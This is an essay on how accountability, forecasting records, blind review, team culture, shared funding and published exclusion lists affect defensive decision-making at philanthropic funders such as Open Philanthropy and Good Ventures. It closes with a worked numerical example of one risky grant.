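Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer only for how it turned out. A surgeon under process accountability has to show that she checked the right things before operating, while under outcome accountability only the patient's recovery matters.

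Most laboratory experiments favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which people who had to explain their methods gave better probability estimates, searched for information more thoroughly and were less likely to keep investing in failing projects. One proposed reason is that people think more clearly when they know a sensible method will protect them from blame whatever the outcome. A hits-based funder would like to give its staff this protection.

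Accountability often does nothing for people's judgement, or harms it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large literature on the subject. Philip Tetlock later said in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017) that people become more self-critical if they expect to answer to someone they respect, do not know that person's views, and are under no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. If they know the person's views, they tend to drift towards them. If they have already made a decision they cannot undo, they put most of their effort into working out why they were right and their critics wrong.

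A programme officer who doesn't have to justify a grant until after it collapses will probably learn little from it. She would learn more by explaining it beforehand to a colleague who has kept his opinion to himself. A donor with well-known dislikes is a poor audience, because she will guess what he wants to hear. Hostile strangers are also a poor audience. Beck quoted Tetlock's earlier warning that people who think an audience has no right to influence them may assert their views more strongly or withdraw. Moskovitz's departure from the EA Forum could be an example of withdrawal, though exhaustion would also explain it.

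The laboratory results may also overstate the benefits of process accountability. Patil and colleagues pointed out that participants usually did not know which methods their judges preferred, so they had to find reasons that almost anyone would accept. Employees, however, know what they must put on their organisation's forms, so they can follow an approved method they think is bad and then cite it as an excuse. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warned US intelligence agencies about "Potemkin-village facades" of rigour meant to deflect awkward questions from outsiders. Analysts may also spend their energy on convincing their bosses that they are thorough, which leaves less for understanding the world.

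In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, accountability sometimes led people to stress whatever was acceptable to those they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgements in fairly simple tasks but not in complex ones. Grantmaking is closer to the complex kind, because a founder's inexperience, for instance, may matter a lot in one project and hardly at all in another where she has a good adviser.

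The results of a 2014–15 forecasting competition are a reason to be wary of judging by process alone. Researchers recruited 1,850 people to forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and trained them in good forecasting practice. They scored some people on accuracy, some on how well they followed good practice, and the rest on an equal mix of the two. They then averaged each group's forecasts and rated them from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). The accuracy group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the practice group 0.33. The practice group also fell further behind over the ten months.

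The practice group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the accuracy group. But readers who changed their forecasts gained no more accuracy from the practice group's explanations than from the accuracy group's. Similarly, a foundation whose staff write excellent memos may be no better at choosing grants.

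Forecasters in that competition had up to 137 questions and learned the answers within months. An AI safety funder may make a few dozen large grants a year and wait a decade to find out whether they mattered, so luck affects its results far more. It can still use results that come quickly, such as whether a grantee hired the staff it promised. Tetlock and Mellers describe how some financial firms reward traders for profits, but only within fixed limits on risk. A trader who makes a fortune by breaking the limits can lose his job. A foundation could similarly require every grant to pass a few checks, such as whether a board can dismiss the founder, and be free to take risks beyond that.

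To judge its decision process, a funder needs a record from before the result was known. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, its staff began writing down numerical forecasts in early 2016. Their grant write-ups typically include the case for the grant, their reservations and their uncertainties. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) includes the table where staff enter a prediction, a probability and a date. They later mark the prediction true, false or not assessed.

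The people who make these forecasts usually score them too, so they can generously score a failure as a success. Having a colleague score the forecasts would remove some of that temptation. Staff had recorded 2,850 predictions by the time of Prieto's review, which found them overconfident when they were about 90% sure. One reader suggested that staff might inflate a forecast to persuade their superiors to approve a grant, in which case the record would show what staff wanted others to think.

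Reviewers should also not know how the grant turned out. Asking them to ignore the result isn't enough. In the heart-surgery experiments, volunteers who said that results should not count were still swayed by them. Suppose a foundation takes the file of a grant that ended in scandal, deletes everything written after the decision, and mixes it with nine files from similar grants that caused no trouble. It then asks three outsiders to pick the weakest case. If nothing in the file sets it apart, each outsider has a 10% chance of picking it, and the chance that two or more will is under 3%. If two do pick it, the warning signs were probably there when the foundation made its decision.

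If none of the three outsiders picks the failed grant, the foundation may have been unlucky, or its staff may have left the warning signs out of the file. The outsiders could also agree because they share a prejudice, for example against applicants without degrees. Some grants are too famous to review this way. Anyone who knows enough about AI to review the 2017 OpenAI grant would recognise it.

### Can a funder say beforehand how many grants will fail?

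A funder that calls its approach hits-based can excuse any number of failures afterwards unless it estimates its success rate in advance. Suppose it makes 20 unrelated grants and says that each has a 20% chance of a great success. It should expect about four successes. The chance of getting one or none is about 7%, so if that happens, it has probably overrated its projects. The chance of getting eight or more is about 3%, and that result, though welcome, would suggest that the funder is choosing safer projects than it claims. The method is useful to a funder worried about defensive choices mainly because it treats too few failures as a warning sign.

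Open Philanthropy already has much of what it would need to learn from failures without becoming defensive. A foundation that records a probability of success for each grant can add them up to estimate how many will succeed, so ten grants with a 70% chance each should produce about seven successes. Open Philanthropy has also supported work it considered unlikely to succeed. According to Coefficient Giving, it once estimated that a criminal-justice campaign had a 20% chance of success. But these forecasts concern single grants, and many of them are about milestones. A grantee can hire every researcher it promised and still do nothing to make AI safer, so counting milestones is a poor way to measure how many great successes a portfolio contains.

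Overconfident forecasts would also make the expected number of failures misleading. If a foundation makes 40 forecasts at 90% and only 80% of them come true, it will have eight failures when it predicted four. Critics would reasonably call that bad judgement, so the foundation should check its old forecasts against what happened before it publishes an expected number of failures.

People can also game a number once their reputation depends on it. Tetlock and Mellers recall that the food company Heinz once paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. Managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at a cost to the company. Forecasters can do something similar by choosing easy questions or insisting that a wrong forecast was "just off on timing". A programme officer could define success so vaguely that almost any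 grant would qualify. If her foundation worried about having too few failures, she could fund some hopeless projects to look bold.

Stating in advance how many grants are expected to fail works best for ordinary failures. A funder should investigate a scandal even if it predicted exactly one, because the prediction doesn't show that staff checked that grantee properly. Failures with a common cause, such as a shared donor's bankruptcy, should count as a single failure.

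### Does it help to look for causes instead of culprits?

Forecasts and files are only useful if staff are honest in them. The survey of 950 German managers linked a forgiving team culture to fewer defensive decisions, but could not show which caused which. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 315 managers in a large organisation, which tested two things that might discourage defensive decisions. The first was psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up or take a risk without being punished for it. The second was authentic leadership, having a boss who is honest, fair and consistent.

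In *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace*, Tran, Nandula and colleagues gave managers at a German public body scenarios based on real situations, with options that served either themselves or the organisation. The managers rated how likely they were to choose each option on a scale from 1 to 4. Neither psychological safety nor authentic leadership made a significant difference alone, but their combination did. About 18% of managers made the most defensive choices when the scenario had neither, compared with 12% when the team was unsafe but the boss was honest. Where people already felt safe, an honest boss made no further difference.

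For a foundation, this suggests that one good director can partly make up for an office where staff don't feel safe, and that staff who already feel safe don't need an inspiring director. A drop from 18% to 12% is useful but modest. The decisions were also hypothetical, and a manager who picks the brave option on a questionnaire may not do so when her job is at stake.

Artinger and colleagues estimate that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue in missed opportunities, but they call this a first estimate. According to Tran and colleagues, it rests on the managers' own guesses. The managers said that 20% of their own most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, but guessed 34% for their colleagues. They also thought a defensive option was worth about 70% as much as the best one, a loss of 30%. Losing 30% on 34% of decisions comes to about 10%,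 while losing it on 20% comes to 6%, so the published figure is close to the one based on the managers' opinion of their colleagues. Nobody measured the missed opportunities directly, and the calculation doesn't show that a grantmaker would lose the same share.

The way a foundation asks about a failure can matter as much as its general culture. Patil and colleagues contrast "justify/defend your views" with "help us to understand why you see things as you do". Both ask for the same information, but the first sounds accusatory. They thought differences like this might explain some of the laboratory results. Experimenters often interviewed people who were judged on their methods, which may have made them feel respected, while people judged on results sometimes got only a bonus or nothing.

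Marx-Fleck and colleagues developed a short questionnaire meant to reveal defensive decisions in organisations. They think people make such decisions to protect their own resources from exhaustion, which resembles Moskovitz's complaint that his energy and attention were running out. A foundation could give staff the questionnaire every year and see whether the answers change after a scandal. However, Marx-Fleck and colleagues have only done preliminary checks on it, and answers from a team of eight can't be very anonymous.

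Never blaming individuals can also protect careless people. A scandal is sometimes fair evidence that someone did not do their job, and an investigation that may only blame "the system" will miss this. A foundation could promise not to penalize anyone for a documented risk that went wrong, but make no such promise to someone who hid a conflict of interest or skipped a required check, since both are wrong even if the grant succeeds.

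Staff who feel safe with one another may still fear the donor. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy's staff needed more time with Good Ventures, and kinder internal meetings would not have given them that.

### Do more donors make blame easier to bear?

A funder could instead let other people make some of the decisions. In the June 2024 forum discussion of Good Ventures' exits, one participant suggested that it endow a regranter, an organisation that gives away other people's money, with one large sum and no conditions. The regranter would be legally independent, and could either spend everything quickly and close or make grants for decades. If it funded something strange, Good Ventures could say that the purpose had been to let others decide.

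Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team told him, "politely and quite correctly", that it was naive to expect critics to accept such an answer. He wrote that the world saw his foundation as "ultimately responsible for the grants downstream of our decisions", and gave the Boudin episode as his example.

Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Good Ventures' reputation. He also disliked the idea of using one for that purpose, because people lose others' trust when they put layers between themselves and something they secretly want to support. He still favoured an endowment because it would create a really independent funder. Moskovitz was sympathetic, and said he might come back to the idea in some years if it proved impossible to attract enough other donors.

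An endowment probably won't protect a donor much from blame, but it may be a good way to get different judgements. If he thinks others would spot good projects he misses, he has a reason to set one up even if critics blame him for every grant.

Habryka said he had worked for years on projects to widen the range of funders, including Lightspeed Grants, a system for new donors to distribute money to important causes. Open Philanthropy had declined to fund its development and discouraged him from working on it. Another participant found the refusal reasonable because Jaan Tallinn was already giving money through Habryka's projects and could pay their costs. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. FTX's arrival had made him feel that a wider range of funders was coming, and he became fixated on funder diversity again once FTX was gone.

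They also disagreed about whether new donors should use the same adviser. Habryka thought that a donor bringing more than about $200 million should hire some of Open Philanthropy's staff and start a separate organisation, since staff who depended on Good Ventures would keep its preferences in mind. Another commenter expected Open Philanthropy to gain independence gradually, as think tanks often do after starting with a single backer. Other donors have since given more than $200 million in a year through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so some are willing to share an adviser with Good Ventures. This doesn't show whether the advice they receive is independent of Good Ventures.

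Having more donors also makes it harder to prevent scandals. One participant wrote that a major harm from FTX was how quickly money reached projects that looked bad, and in their view were bad, which made the whole movement look bad. They wanted better publicity and more funders but did not expect to get both.

Suppose a harmful project applies to five donors, each of whom has a 10% chance of failing to see the danger. If they judge independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fund it. If a strange but excellent project applies to the same five donors, and each has a 30% chance of seeing its merit, it has an 83% chance of getting money, compared with 30% if there were only one donor. More donors make funding more likely for both good and bad unusual projects, so whether the field gains depends on how many of each apply and how much harm the bad ones do. Donors can reduce the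 danger by telling one another why they rejected an applicant, but if they always follow one another's advice, they act as a single donor.

### Should funders publish what they will not fund?

Other donors can fill a gap only if they know about it. The reader who got Muehlhauser to confirm Good Ventures' limits on right-of-centre policy work argued that a funder critical to a field needs to be fairly open about what it refuses, so that everyone else can adjust. The reader did not think people should criticise donors for refusing projects that conflict with their values. Someone who learns that Good Ventures will not fund the area he cares about might keep his well-paid job and donate to that area instead of working in it. Someone about to start an organisation needs to know whether the largest funder will ever consider it.

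Muehlhauser doubted that the limits should affect what people did, because other donors were ready to fund good proposals. He has a point, but those donors can only help applicants who know about them.

The argument was hard to follow partly because "Open Philanthropy is funding this" had changed meaning. Habryka pointed out that Good Ventures used to accept almost every recommendation, so a refusal normally meant that staff didn't think the project was good enough. Now it might mean that staff liked the project but the donor did not. Applicants should improve their proposal if staff found it too weak, but look for another funder if only the donor objected. Muehlhauser agreed that people should stop using the phrase, and said his team was still changing its habits. Funders could tell each applicant which of the two had happened.

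A list of exclusions would have helped donors in June 2024, when they had to rely on forum users to work out most of the areas losing funding. One commenter asked whether staff would comment on the grants they would have recommended without the new policy, since the commenter and other donors might want to fund them. Those comments would be more useful than a list of subjects because they would also share the staff's judgement. Staff would need to ask applicants for permission, since some would not want it made public that a major funder had turned them down.

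Moskovitz objected that every detail he published started another argument. A short list without reasons would give critics less to dispute, though they would certainly ask for the reasons. Some exclusions are also hard to publish. "We do not fund research on shrimp" would offend few people, but a list of groups that a donor finds loathsome would insult those groups and might create a legal risk.

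A published list of excluded subjects can also encourage defensiveness. A programme officer who dislikes difficult proposals can use the list to reject them, even when the donor would have made an exception. Grantees may also avoid anything that resembles an excluded subject. But they already do this when they have to guess what is excluded, and a clear list at least tells them which subjects they don't need to avoid. Giving each exclusion an expiry date would force the donor to reconsider it, as Good Ventures reconsidered its exclusion of digital minds in 2025.

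### What would happen to one risky grant?

The earlier example of grants R and S shows how these remedies work together. Grant R had a small chance of a great success and was worth 18 units to the mission, while the safer grant S was worth 9. Because the programme officer feared embarrassment, R was worth only 7 to her and S 8.2, so she chose S.

Suppose she now has to write down R's odds before deciding (a 20% chance of great success, a 75% chance of achieving nothing and a 5% chance of scandal) and explain them to a colleague whose opinion she does not know. She also knows that later reviewers will see this file but not the result. If this halves the embarrassment of a plain failure, from 8 units to 4, R becomes worth 10 to her and S 8.6, so she chooses R.

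Her foundation includes R in a set of ten similar grants and announces that it expects about two great successes, seven or eight grants that achieve nothing, and one scandal for every two such sets. If people believe the announcement, a plain failure no longer embarrasses her. R is now worth 13 to her and S is worth 9. She still fears a scandal, but not enough to make her choose S.

Then R does end in scandal, because its founder has been paying himself from the grant. Her director asks what she noticed before the decision. She admits that one person controlled the charity's bank account, and that she left this out of the file because the form had no place for it. If the foundation had been looking for someone to blame, she would have been wise to say nothing. The foundation starts asking every applicant to say who can approve payments, and keeps funding projects as ambitious as R.

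Sharing R with a second donor might have made the decision easier or harder, depending on how critics assigned blame. If each donor paid half, the officer could count half of R's value, or 9 units. If critics also split the blame, her expected loss from a scandal would fall from 5 units to 2.5, so her half of R would be worth 6.5 to her, compared with 4.5 for half of S. But Moskovitz found that critics do not divide blame so neatly. If she still took all the blame, her half of R would be worth only 4, and she would go back to S.

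Finally, suppose the foundation's donor refuses to fund anything like R, whatever the odds. If the foundation doesn't disclose this, R's founders may spend six months on a proposal that has no chance and then give up. If it says so on its website, they can go straight to other donors. If another donor with money to spare funds R, the mission gets the 18 units from R as well as the 9 from S.
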